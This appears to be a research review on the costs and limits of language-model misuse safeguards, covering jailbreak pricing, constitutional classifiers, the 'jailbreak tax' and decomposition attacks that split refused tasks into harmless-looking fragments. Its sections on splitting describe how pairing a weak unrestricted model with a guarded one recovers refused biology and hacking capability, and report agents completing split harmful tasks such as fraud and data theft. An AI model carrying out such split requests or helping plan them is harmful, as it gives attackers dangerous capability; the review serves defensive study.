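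The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound for this method of searching, and all the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The study also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. These cost more but can work better against strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, withstood all 1,500 attacks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak has got it to help with cyberattacks.

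If one model refuses an attacker, they will probably try several others, as FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). If Grok 4.5 could do the job, finding a jailbreak would therefore cost about $58, however good Fable 5's safeguards were.

### Costs on both sides

Those figures cover only the attacker's side. Anthropic has published figures for both sides for its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on artificial examples based on written rules about what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which went through thousands of hours of red-teaming. Its successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reports that the original system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

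Cunningham and colleagues compared a version of that design with three newer ones. They asked red-teamers to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real requests refused | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts |
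|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, which checks requests and answers separately | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Checks each answer together with its request | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Adds a cheaper first check | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Uses the model's internal activity for the first check | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The final design needs little extra compute because its first check reuses calculations the model already made while writing its answer. Only about 5.5% of traffic then goes to a separate classifier. If the earlier design had the original's 23% compute overhead, the final one adds less than 1%.

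The red-teamers found four jailbreaks for the earlier design that got answers to all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. They spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found no jailbreak that got all eight answers. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

A single jailbreak is weak evidence about the jailbreak rate. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would be one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic's bounty programme also didn't attract every capable attacker. Experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

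The final design refused one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the over-refusal rate is lower. If each refusal costs a user $40, as in the earlier invented example, the average cost is two cents per request. The attacker's 30 hours cost $3,000 at $100 an hour, so the ratio of the attacker's cost to the legitimate user's looks excellent.

But that average includes customers who never ask about biology or chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues noted that the check on internal activity, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The 0.05% figure also predates Fable 5's much broader biology blocks, so a biologist can learn very little from it about using that model.

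OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for trained refusals on both harmful and harmless biology requests. The share of severe requests that the model handled unsafely fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, while over-refusal of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Both tests left out the separate filters, and neither used a representative sample of traffic. Even so, a large reduction in unsafe answers came with a small rise in over-refusal, at least in absolute terms.

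OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts per success with Astra and 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI says the prompts in these fixed tests were meant to defeat earlier models.

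### The jailbreak tax

An answer that gets past the safeguards may still be wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, measures this loss of quality. Harmful answers are difficult to mark, so the experiments use questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems. The researchers make a model refuse these questions, jailbreak it, and compare its answers with those it gave before. The jailbreak tax is

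JTax = (U₀ − U₁) / U₀

where U₀ is the original model's accuracy and U₁ is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak succeeded. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. Attempts that end in a refusal don't count, because they reflect the strength of the safeguards rather than the quality of the answers.

The tax can be high. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two complex jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other, so the taxes were about 56% and 34%.

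Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions about biology and other sciences. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. This is partly because weaker models often failed to parse the more convoluted jailbreaks.

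Jailbreaks varied widely around this average. Most of the 28 hardly ever got past Anthropic's current classifier. Some complex ones got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The exception was the UK AI Security Institute's automated method from February. It got past the classifier in 92% to 100% of tests on the three models the classifier protects, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

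Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. The loss was generally larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. But according to Penligent's account of the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. How much performance an attacker loses on long tasks probably depends on whether they have one of the best jailbreaks.

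For an attacker who can recognise a failed answer and try again, a 40% loss of accuracy multiplies the cost of each finished task by 1/0.6, or about 1.7, while a 2% loss raises it by only about 2%. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer until an experiment fails, which can cost far more than another request. A model that loses accuracy when jailbroken can still be the attacker's best choice. On every set of questions, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort was more accurate when jailbroken than the older Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak.

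### Fixed cost and cost per use

The hours that experts spend finding a jailbreak are a fixed cost, which they pay once. Lost quality and replacement accounts are costs per use. The safeguards then add, for each harmful task,

F/n + c

where F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, n is the number of tasks it serves before it stops working, and c is the extra cost of each use.

Suppose a jailbreak takes 10 expert hours at $100 an hour, so F is $1,000. As in the earlier example, a harmful task costs $100 without safeguards, and safeguards raise the cost of a comparable legitimate task from $100 to $102. The table leaves out any cheaper route the attacker may have.

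| What happens to the jailbreak | Added cost per harmful task | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses it once | $1,000 | 10.8 |
| The developer patches it after 20 tasks | $50 | 1.47 |
| It serves 1,000 tasks, but each $40 account lasts for only 10 | $1 + $4 = $5 | 1.03 |
| It serves 1,000 tasks without bans | $1 | 0.99 |

In the last case, the safeguards burden legitimate users proportionally slightly more than the attacker, even though the jailbreak took 10 hours to find. Sharing a jailbreak has the same effect as reusing it. If 1,000 people each use it once, 999 of them didn't have to find it themselves.

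Developers can limit the reuse of a jailbreak by patching it, and they are more likely to learn about one that many people share. Timm and colleagues expected companies to have patched widely circulated attacks, so they adapted the public ones. Their results on Grok and Gemini suggest that attackers can still reuse much of their earlier work after a developer blocks the exact wording. Developers therefore have to fix the underlying weakness and look for new ones before attackers do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This is also a fixed cost, but OpenAI can spread it over all its customers.

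Developers also have to know about a jailbreak before they can patch it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix the jailbreaks they know about, but that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic has warned that malicious researchers may have a reason to sell jailbreaks if reporting them doesn't pay well. A buyer would then pay part of the fixed cost and spend no time finding the jailbreak.

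Bans raise the cost per use if the company's account monitoring detects the misuse. The red-teamers who tested Anthropic's final design averaged over 100 attempts an hour, and an ordinary customer working at that rate would give the company many chances to notice.

OpenAI bases its case for releasing GPT-5.6 partly on the effort that safeguards add to each use. It expects that a person developing a biological weapon would need repeated help with problems, so frequent refusals or bans would get in the way. For cyberattacks, it argues that useful help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that the effort required would rise exponentially if an attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each exchange.

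Whether the rise is exponential depends on how much an attacker must redo after a failure. In a task with 50 exchanges that each succeed 90% of the time, an attacker who has to start again after any failure completes only about one run in 190, while one who can repeat just the failed exchange needs about 56 exchanges in total. Bans make it more likely that the attacker has to start again. A universal jailbreak avoids these failures by working throughout the task, as the one for GPT-5.5 did, which is why OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks.

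### Casual and determined users

Most of these measurements come from experts, but many people who might misuse a model are neither experts nor very persistent. On one view, refusals could prevent most of the potential harm because most of these people would give up quickly. Even people who attempt mass violence are often incompetent and put in little effort. Similarly, a locked front door prevents many burglaries, even though a burglar could break a window.

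The opposing view is that the worst harm will come from the few people who persist, and that refusals barely slow them down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used them. These cases show that refusals don't deter everyone, but not how many others gave up. A company could count the accounts that stop asking after a refusal, but it couldn't tell whether the users had abandoned the plan or gone to a competitor.

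Both views can be right about different kinds of harm. Suppose that 950 casual and 50 determined people want to misuse a model, and that refusals stop 90% of the casual ones and 10% of the determined ones. If each person would do the same amount of harm, refusals prevent 86% of the total. If each determined person would do 100 times as much harm as a casual one, refusals prevent 23%. Harassment and petty fraud may be closer to the first case, and attacks on hospitals or the use of biological weapons closer to the second.

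A determined novice may be willing to spend months on a project but unable to develop a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours. Safeguards can stop that person as long as nobody shares a working jailbreak and no capable model is easy to break. FAR.AI says that anyone could find the components of some of its successful jailbreaks with about 15 minutes of searching online, so even a casual user may have little trouble with the models that have the weakest safeguards.

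## Why can a refused task be split into requests that a model answers?

Splitting a task, unlike a jailbreak, doesn't depend on the model making a mistake. Better training and more accurate filters have made jailbreaks harder to find but do much less to stop splitting.

Suppose a model refused to help anyone build a robot. A user could still ask how long a battery of a certain size will run a small motor, which motor can push five kilograms up a ramp, and what kind of sensor can detect a wall 30 centimetres away. Someone repairing an electric wheelchair might also ask about the motor, and someone fitting a parking aid might ask about the sensor. None of the answers describes a robot, and the user combines them without the model's help, so the requests don't reveal their purpose.

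Some jailbreaks also take several messages, but they gradually lead one conversation towards a forbidden answer, which a filter can still catch. A user who splits a task across separate conversations may not need a forbidden answer at all.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call a legitimate request a "matched control" if it asks for the same help as an attacker's fragment. The wheelchair owner's question is a matched control for the robot builder's. The two could be identical word for word, so, as with other dual-use requests, a filter that reads only the text has to treat them alike. A more accurate filter wouldn't help, because the difference lies in what each person does with the answer.

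In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) used the term "mosaic prompts" for permitted requests whose answers can be combined into a forbidden output. The attacker already knows how the parts fit together and only needs the model to supply them. The researchers argued that no rule about which outputs to allow can prevent this without severely limiting the model's usefulness. They concluded that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and manage it with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

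### Dividing the work between two models

Some parts of a task may reveal a harmful purpose however the attacker words them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that an attacker can give those parts to a different model. They observed that many harmful tasks combine hard but harmless parts with easy but harmful ones, so the attacker can use the guarded model for the hard parts and a weaker, unrestricted model for the rest. In the robot example, the guarded model could write the difficult motor-control software while the weaker model writes the simple assembly guide, the only document that has to mention a robot.

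Jones and colleagues describe the attack as a series of turns. On each turn, the attacker looks at the models' outputs so far, chooses a model and writes a request for it. The attacker wins if one of the outputs does the harmful job, and loses if none has after N turns. Adding a second model helps only if it has a strength that the first one lacks. An attacker who could do the whole task alone would gain nothing from either model.

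In some of the experiments, a person chose how to divide the task. In others, the weak model proposed related but harmless tasks, the guarded model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. For the robot, the related tasks might be a motorised curtain and an automatic cat feeder.

The results are now mostly of historical interest. The guarded models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and the tasks included writing deliberately flawed code and making explicit images. Pairs of models usually did better than either model alone. In the most striking case, a pair succeeded at 43% of the coding tasks, while neither model managed more than about 3% alone. When Jones and colleagues had a single model do every part of a split task, the results usually improved little or got worse, so most of the gain came from combining two models.

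The experiments had weaknesses. GPT-4 judged the code and also played the social media users whom the attacker tried to manipulate. The researchers didn't try very hard to jailbreak the guarded models, and they acknowledge that stronger jailbreaks might have worked better than splitting on some tasks. But the exact figures don't affect their main point, which is that a guarded model that refuses every harmful request can still contribute to harm. A developer who tests that model alone won't discover this. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models and continuing after release, because each new model can be combined with existing ones.

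An attacker can use an unrestricted model instead of splitting the task, or use one to help split it, so better unrestricted models can make both routes easier.

### Measuring what an attacker learns

*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) measures what an attacker gains by how the attacker's beliefs change. Counting harmful answers can't show this gain when no single answer is harmful. The paper distinguishes a "security adversary", who tries to force a forbidden output, from an "inferential adversary", who tries to work out forbidden knowledge from the model's answers, even if every answer looks innocent.

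Suppose that the forbidden question, q, is which of four motors would suit the robot, and that the correct answer is a\*. Before asking the model anything, the attacker gives a\* a probability of p(a\*|q). After a series of permitted questions and answers, h, that probability becomes p(a\*|h, q). The leakage is

leakage = p(a\*|h, q) × log [ p(a\*|h, q) / p(a\*|q) ]

The logarithm reflects how many times more likely the correct answer now seems to the attacker. Multiplying by the final probability gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up nearly certain. If the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is right.

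A developer doesn't know what an attacker already believes or will ask. The proposed safety standard therefore covers the worst case:

I(p; q₁, …, qₖ) ≤ ε, for every p in Φ and every choice of q₁, …, qₖ

Here k is the number of questions the attacker can ask, and q₁ to qₖ are the questions. Φ is the set of starting beliefs that attackers might hold, and p is any one of them. I is the expected leakage, averaged over the model's possible answers. It counts every answer to q that would be dangerous to know, but excludes information that makes the attacker confident of a harmless wrong answer. The developer chooses the limit, ε.

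An attacker can ask each question in a new conversation, so a safeguard may have to judge each answer without seeing the others. If it keeps the leakage from any single answer to at most ε, the total from k answers is at most

kε + D

where D allows for answers that reveal more together than they do separately. Even if D is zero, a developer who wants to keep the total below 1 has to limit each answer to 0.1 for an attacker with ten questions, and to 0.001 for one with a thousand. For an attacker who can keep opening new accounts, k has no obvious maximum.

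### What the bound implies for usefulness

One way to meet the limit is to withhold answers at random. The model gives its real answer with probability t and an uninformative reply otherwise, where t is ε divided by the largest possible leakage from any single answer (or 1, if that is smaller). If the largest leakage is 2 and ε is 0.1, then t is 0.05, and the model gives its real answer to only one request in 20 on average. Glukhov and colleagues show that if the uninformative replies are useless, the model's expected usefulness is also multiplied by t, so in this example it falls to 5% of its original level.

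If users can repeat a refused request, the robot builder and the wheelchair owner each need 20 attempts on average to get an answer about the motor. The safeguard increases the effort by the same factor for harmful and legitimate use, so the cost ratio for that piece of help is 1.

A more general result applies to every safeguard that keeps each answer within the limit:

usefulness ≤ ε + H + J

Usefulness is the information a legitimate user gains from an answer. H is how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the user's question. J is the information the answer gives about harmless answers to the forbidden question. The inequality holds for every forbidden question and every attacker's starting beliefs, so the smallest value of H + J sets the limit.

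For a gardener asking about roses, H is large, because a person could know everything about robots and still be unsure how to prune a rose. The bound therefore barely limits how useful the answer can be. For a wheelchair engineer who needs exactly the fact about motors that the robot builder needs, H is zero. The answer can be very useful only if J is large, which would mean steering attackers towards a harmless conclusion. Glukhov and colleagues say this may be difficult.

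Developers can't easily apply this standard because they would have to list the forbidden questions and estimate attackers' beliefs. The worst case may also be much worse than anything a real attacker achieves. The result applies to safeguards that use only a request and the model's answer. Verified access and stateful monitoring, which evaluates a request together with earlier ones, can use other information to treat the engineer and the robot builder differently. For safeguards without such information, though, the mathematics supports the argument about matched controls that the loss to legitimate users comes from overlapping needs and would remain even with a perfect classifier.

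### When splitting helps

Splitting a task helps an attacker only if the task can be divided, the separate requests hide its purpose, the guarded model's answers contribute something useful, and someone can plan the requests and combine the answers. Sun and colleagues built similar conditions into their tests, and 262 of the 491 tasks they screened qualified. The others failed because the parts or the assembled result didn't work.

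Some tasks can't be split into smaller requests. If a model refused to give a restaurant's phone number, no set of questions about the menu and opening hours would reveal it. Glukhov and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a small model to split multiple-choice questions. For some questions about a single fact, the fragment the model produced was just the original question.

Fragments can also reveal the purpose of the task. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of the fragments and GPT-5 only 48%, even though the fragments were supposed to look harmless. Dividing a task more finely made the requests look more ordinary, but a very small fragment may leave out something the model needs. In Glukhov and colleagues' tests, some fragments were questions about the value of a variable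 in a computer program that wasn't included, and the model replied that it couldn't see any code. An attacker may therefore have to choose between including enough context to get a useful answer and leaving out enough to avoid a refusal.

The guarded model may add nothing to what an attacker can already do with a weak model. For their test, Brown and colleagues collected 1,227 questions that strong models could answer but safety-trained models refused. After they removed those that weak models got right more than once in five attempts, only 50 questions on biology and an additional set on cybersecurity remained. An attacker could probably have answered most of the refused questions without the guarded model. But these were multiple-choice questions adapted from an existing test, and a real project may require more than choosing between four answers. Jones and colleagues also found a small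 gain on coding tasks, where a weak model succeeded at 25% alone and 31% with the strongest guarded model.

Finally, someone has to know which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. A person who doesn't know that a robot needs a motor controller won't ask about one. A model can do some of this work, and in several of these experiments a small model wrote all the fragments. But the quality of the plan still matters. Brown and colleagues got better results against six of seven guarded models by using more fragments and training the planning model on harmless questions. Combining the answers also takes ability. One of the weak models that Jones and colleagues tested succeeded at only 4% of the coding tasks, even when the strongest guarded model had done the hard part.

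### What splitting costs

A hobbyist whom the model is willing to help can describe the whole robot in one request. An attacker who splits the same task has several extra costs:

- Planning takes time and knowledge. Someone has to work out what the parts are, word each request so that it makes sense alone, and revise the plan when the model refuses a fragment.
- The guarded model lacks context. It can't adapt its answer to a purpose it doesn't know about, so it may recommend a motor that suits a wheelchair but is too heavy for the robot.
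- Errors are easier to miss. A model that sees the whole design may notice that the battery supplies 12 volts and the motor needs 24, but across separate conversations only the attacker can notice.
- Integration falls to the attacker or to the weaker model. Even correct answers may use different units or make incompatible assumptions.
- The attacker sends more requests. Tasks in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of split tasks, have six fragments on average and between three and nine in all. The charges for a few extra requests are usually small, but each request is another opportunity for a refusal and leaves another record for the provider's monitoring.

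Brown and colleagues measured the overall effect of splitting on quality by testing it on questions that the strong model was willing to answer directly. Splitting these questions gave worse results than asking them whole. A legitimate user can ask the whole question and avoid that loss, unless the model refuses it by mistake.

Research on dividing ordinary work among several copies of a model gives a rough idea of how much overhead splitting a task can add. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single models with teams that had the same computing budget. Coordination added 58% to 515% overhead, depending on how the team was organised. Teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single model in a planning game where each step depended on earlier ones, but 57% to 81% better in financial analysis, where members could investigate different sources at the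 same time.

Splitting a task therefore doesn't always reduce quality, and an attacker whose task divides as easily as the financial analysis might lose very little quality. But the comparison may be too favourable to attackers, because most of the teams could share whatever context their members needed, while an attacker has to leave out anything that would reveal the purpose.

Kim and colleagues estimated that checking also reduced the extra work caused by errors passing between team members. This work grew by a factor of 17.2 when the members worked separately and nobody checked their results, but by 4.4 when a coordinator checked them first. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. An attacker who can recognise a wrong answer can do this checking. A novice often can't, and may discover the mistake only when the finished robot doesn't move.

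*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for the extra cost of dividing a job whose steps follow one another:

extra cost ÷ original cost = Σ(c + rⱼ) ÷ (k × s)

The job has k steps, each costing s. Each handover between workers costs c in communication, and rebuilding the lost context at handover j costs rⱼ. Σ adds up these costs over all the handovers. If a job has ten steps at $10 each, and five handovers that each cost $6 in communication and $4 in rebuilding context, splitting it adds 50% to the cost. The paper concludes that dividing such a job is a net loss unless one of the workers contributes new information or a new ability. A legitimate user who can give the whole job to the guarded model therefore has no reason to divide it, but the attacker does, because the unrestricted model can't do the hard parts.

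The cost ratio depends partly on how often the attacker can reuse a plan. Suppose planning costs $500 and the other burdens of splitting add $50 to each task. As in the earlier examples, either task costs $100 without safeguards, and the legitimate one costs $102 with them. An attacker who uses the plan once pays $650, for a cost ratio of about 6.4. An attacker who uses it for 100 similar tasks pays $155 per task, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5.

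A jailbreak exploits a flaw that a developer can patch, but a good plan for splitting a refused task uses only questions that legitimate users also ask. A developer who judges requests one at a time can block the plan only by refusing at least one of those questions.

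## How much refused capability does splitting recover in tests?

Researchers have tested splitting on exam questions, hacking exercises, office work and fraud, and it usually gets past refusals. But attackers gain only if the answers let them finish a task they would otherwise have failed. Some of the most striking results overstate that gain because they compare splitting with the wrong alternative.

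### What a valid test needs

Brown and colleagues set three conditions for a task that can show what splitting is worth to an attacker:

- The unrestricted model fails at it. Otherwise the attacker doesn't need the guarded model.
- The guarded model refuses it when someone asks directly. Otherwise the attacker doesn't need to split it.
- A strong model could do it if it were willing. Otherwise splitting has nothing to recover.

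Popular safety tests often fail to meet one of these conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading test of dangerous knowledge, so there were almost no refusals to get around. In parts of another test, most models, including weak ones that anyone can download, scored over 80% after a simple jailbreak.

The measure that follows from these conditions is misuse uplift:

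misuse uplift = success rate with the guarded model − success rate with the unrestricted model alone

Both rates have to come from the same harmful tasks. Suppose again that a model refuses to help anyone build a robot. An unrestricted model produces 30 working designs out of 100 on its own, and 50 when it can also ask the guarded model harmless-looking questions. The uplift is 20 percentage points, even though the guarded model would have refused all 100 direct requests. Comparing the 50% with the guarded model's 0% would give a gain of 50 points, two and a half times the attacker's actual gain.

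### Refused biology questions

To build a test that met the conditions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions into harder and more dangerous ones. Filtering left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates. The three rounds of question-writing described in the paper's appendix add up to 7,500 candidates, so 1% or less survived. The new questions had no answer key, so an answer counted as correct if three strong models agreed on it. Models' scores on the test closely followed their general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, which suggests that the questions measure knowledge.

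A small unrestricted model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the fragments and combined the answers. Each attack method could send the guarded model up to 12 requests per question. The second version of splitting used more fragments and a planner with extra training.

| Guarded model | Correct when asked directly | Four jailbreak methods | Splitting, first and second versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 1.3% to 18.7% | 45.3%, 50.6% |
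| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% to 46.7% | 41.6%, 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% to 67.3% | 52.8%, 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 32.7% to 56.7% | 52.0%, 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 42.0% to 70.7% | 68.4%, 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% to 88.7% | 79.3%, 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.0% to 86.1% | 82.0%, 81.2% |

Splitting had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, where three of the four jailbreak methods reached only 13% to 19% and the other did no better than asking directly. Jailbreaks did better against Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which refused less often. A likely reason is that a successful jailbreak gets the whole answer from the strong model, whereas splitting leaves the final answer to the weak one.

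Splitting raised GPT-5's score from 1.3% to 50.6%, but its help added only 17 to 23 points to what the attacker could score without it. Qwen2.5-7B alone scored between 28% and 33% when it wrote and answered its own fragments. The larger rise overstates the gain because the questions are multiple-choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. A model that refuses everything therefore scores zero, while guessing among four options would score about 25%.

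A correction for guessing makes the gain slightly larger. If an attacker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 30% then means knowing about 7% of the answers, and 50.6% means knowing about 34%. On this estimate, splitting gave the attacker roughly a quarter of the knowledge the test covers, which is substantial given that the model refused almost every question.

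The results for the two Claude models are weaker evidence than those for GPT-5, because Brown and colleagues used Claude's refusals to choose the questions, so Claude was bound to score badly when asked directly. They did not use GPT-5 to choose the questions. With only 50 questions, a different selection could easily have moved a score near 50% by seven points, but GPT-5's gap between jailbreaks and splitting is much wider than that.

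The choice of unrestricted model matters at least as much as the choice of attack. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger downloadable models, using six fragments per question. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B scored 73% either way. Both models scored higher alone than the small model did with GPT-5's help.

Llama-3.1-405B appeared to gain much more, rising from 34% to 71%, but it had refused some of the questions, which lowered its score when working alone. An attacker would probably remove those refusals first, so the true uplift would be smaller.

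The cybersecurity version of the test produced smaller gains. The guarded models refused fewer of those questions, so there was less for splitting to recover. This version also had only 15 questions, so a single answer moved the score by almost seven percentage points.

### The loss on questions a model will answer

Brown and colleagues found that splitting lowered GPT-4.1's scores on questions it answered when asked directly. On the questions it refused, accuracy rose with the number of fragments. This pattern counts against the explanation that the gain came from extra computation rather than from avoiding refusals. Models often do better with more computation, and a dozen answers take more than one, but the extra computation should have helped on the answered questions too.

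This control is the most direct evidence that splitting makes answers worse, because the questions and the strong model stayed the same and only the way of asking changed. An attacker who is refused has to accept the worse answer, so the refusal makes the harmful task harder even though splitting gets around it.

Some of the loss may come from the weaker model, Mixtral-8x22B, which had to combine the answers and could misread or reject a correct one. If so, an attacker with a better unrestricted model would lose less. The experiment also doesn't measure how much capability an attacker loses by splitting longer work. In a multiple-choice test, a model with a partly wrong understanding can still pick the right letter, but in a long project the same misunderstanding may spoil every later step.

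### Hacking tasks with many steps

*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment at Microsoft on longer tasks. The researchers gave each task to an unrestricted model on their own machines and let it consult a guarded model about individual steps. Each consultation was a new conversation, so the guarded model had no record of the overall task or of earlier questions.

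The tests used two public collections of security tasks. CyBench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, each with a hidden answer. BountyBench is harder and uses real flaws in published software. A BountyBench solution counts only if the attack works on the flawed version and fails on the fixed one. Programs grade the solutions in both collections, so the results don't depend on an AI judge.

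For each pair of models, Russinovich and colleagues selected tasks that met their versions of the three conditions. The strong model had solved the task within three attempts, but refused it after the researchers added a strict safety policy to the request. The unrestricted model had failed all three of its attempts to solve the task alone, using software that kept notes, recovered from errors and put answers into the right form. It used the same software when consulting the strong model, so that improvements from the software would not be attributed to the strong model's help.

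The strongest of the four unrestricted models, Gemma-4-31B, recovered the following shares of the selected tasks, while the other three recovered less.

| | Consulting GPT-5.5 | Consulting Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| CyBench | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 |
| BountyBench | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

These fractions are not misuse uplift as defined above, because they leave out every task that Gemma could already do or that the strong model couldn't. Each collection had 43 tasks that the researchers could score. Eight more successes on CyBench is an uplift of about 19 points. On BountyBench, Gemma solved 14 tasks without help, and three more would take it from 33% to 40%, an uplift of seven points. (This assumes that an attacker consults the guarded model only after failing alone.)

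The refusals are the weakest part of the design. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved all the selected tasks with only their companies' own safeguards, and refused them only under the added policy. A real attacker would therefore have had no reason to split them. The experiment shows that splitting can defeat a stricter policy than the companies applied to these tasks, but not how often it would succeed on tasks the companies do block, which may be harder to disguise.

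The policy covered every fragment as well as the whole task. It required the guarded model to judge all the assistance in a conversation together, but this could have little effect when each conversation contained a single request.

Luck may also account for some of the recoveries. Suppose the unrestricted model solves a task one time in five. It has a 51% chance of failing three attempts, which would put the task on the list. Given three more attempts, it has a 49% chance of solving the task even if the guarded model contributes nothing. Russinovich and colleagues did not give the unrestricted model three more attempts without consultation, and they call the results on selected tasks primarily descriptive. The other unrestricted models had the same second chance and recovered less, so luck probably isn't the main explanation.

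The results also give a second indication of how much splitting reduces quality. GPT-5.5 had solved all 14 of the selected CyBench tasks, while Gemma with GPT-5.5's help solved eight. This is a jailbreak tax (the share of a model's accuracy that an attacker loses) of 43%. On BountyBench the tax is 67%. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved, and it might not solve all of them again. Still, a defender who is allowed to give GPT-5.5 the whole task has a considerable advantage over an attacker who has to work through Gemma.

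Splitting sometimes took few requests. On one BountyBench task, Gemma succeeded after three consultations with either guarded model. So few requests would cost little and give a provider little to notice. Most of the attacker's effort would probably go into building the supporting software. Russinovich and colleagues are withholding theirs from the public because it would make the attack much easier to repeat at scale. The effort of building it, like that of finding a jailbreak, wouldn't grow with the number of tasks.

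The same study tested biology with written answers instead of tasks that either succeed or fail. An AI judge scored the answers out of 100 using a human expert's criteria. Gemma averaged 62.3 alone, 75.3 with the supporting software and 83.1 when it could also consult a guarded model. Of the 20.8-point rise, 13 points came from software that an attacker can run without any guarded model, and 7.8 came from consultation. The software also gave Gemma information about the marking criteria, so part of the 13-point gain may have come from that information.

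Consultation helped least where the questions made the harmful intent apparent. We would expect this from the argument about matched controls, since the guarded model can refuse such questions without turning away many legitimate users. Like Brown and colleagues' test, this one measures the quality of text, so a plan that scores 83 may be no more likely to work in a laboratory than one that scores 75.

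### Agents inside a simulated company

An agent is a model that can take actions such as changing files or sending messages. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested agents on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with its own databases, code storage and staff chat. The tasks fell into eight groups, such as financial crime and stealing data. Each agent received every task whole and then as a series of separate requests, with its memory cleared after each one. The results of earlier requests stayed in the company's systems, so later requests could build on them.

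| Agent | Whole tasks refused | Split tasks with a refusal | Whole tasks completed | Split tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

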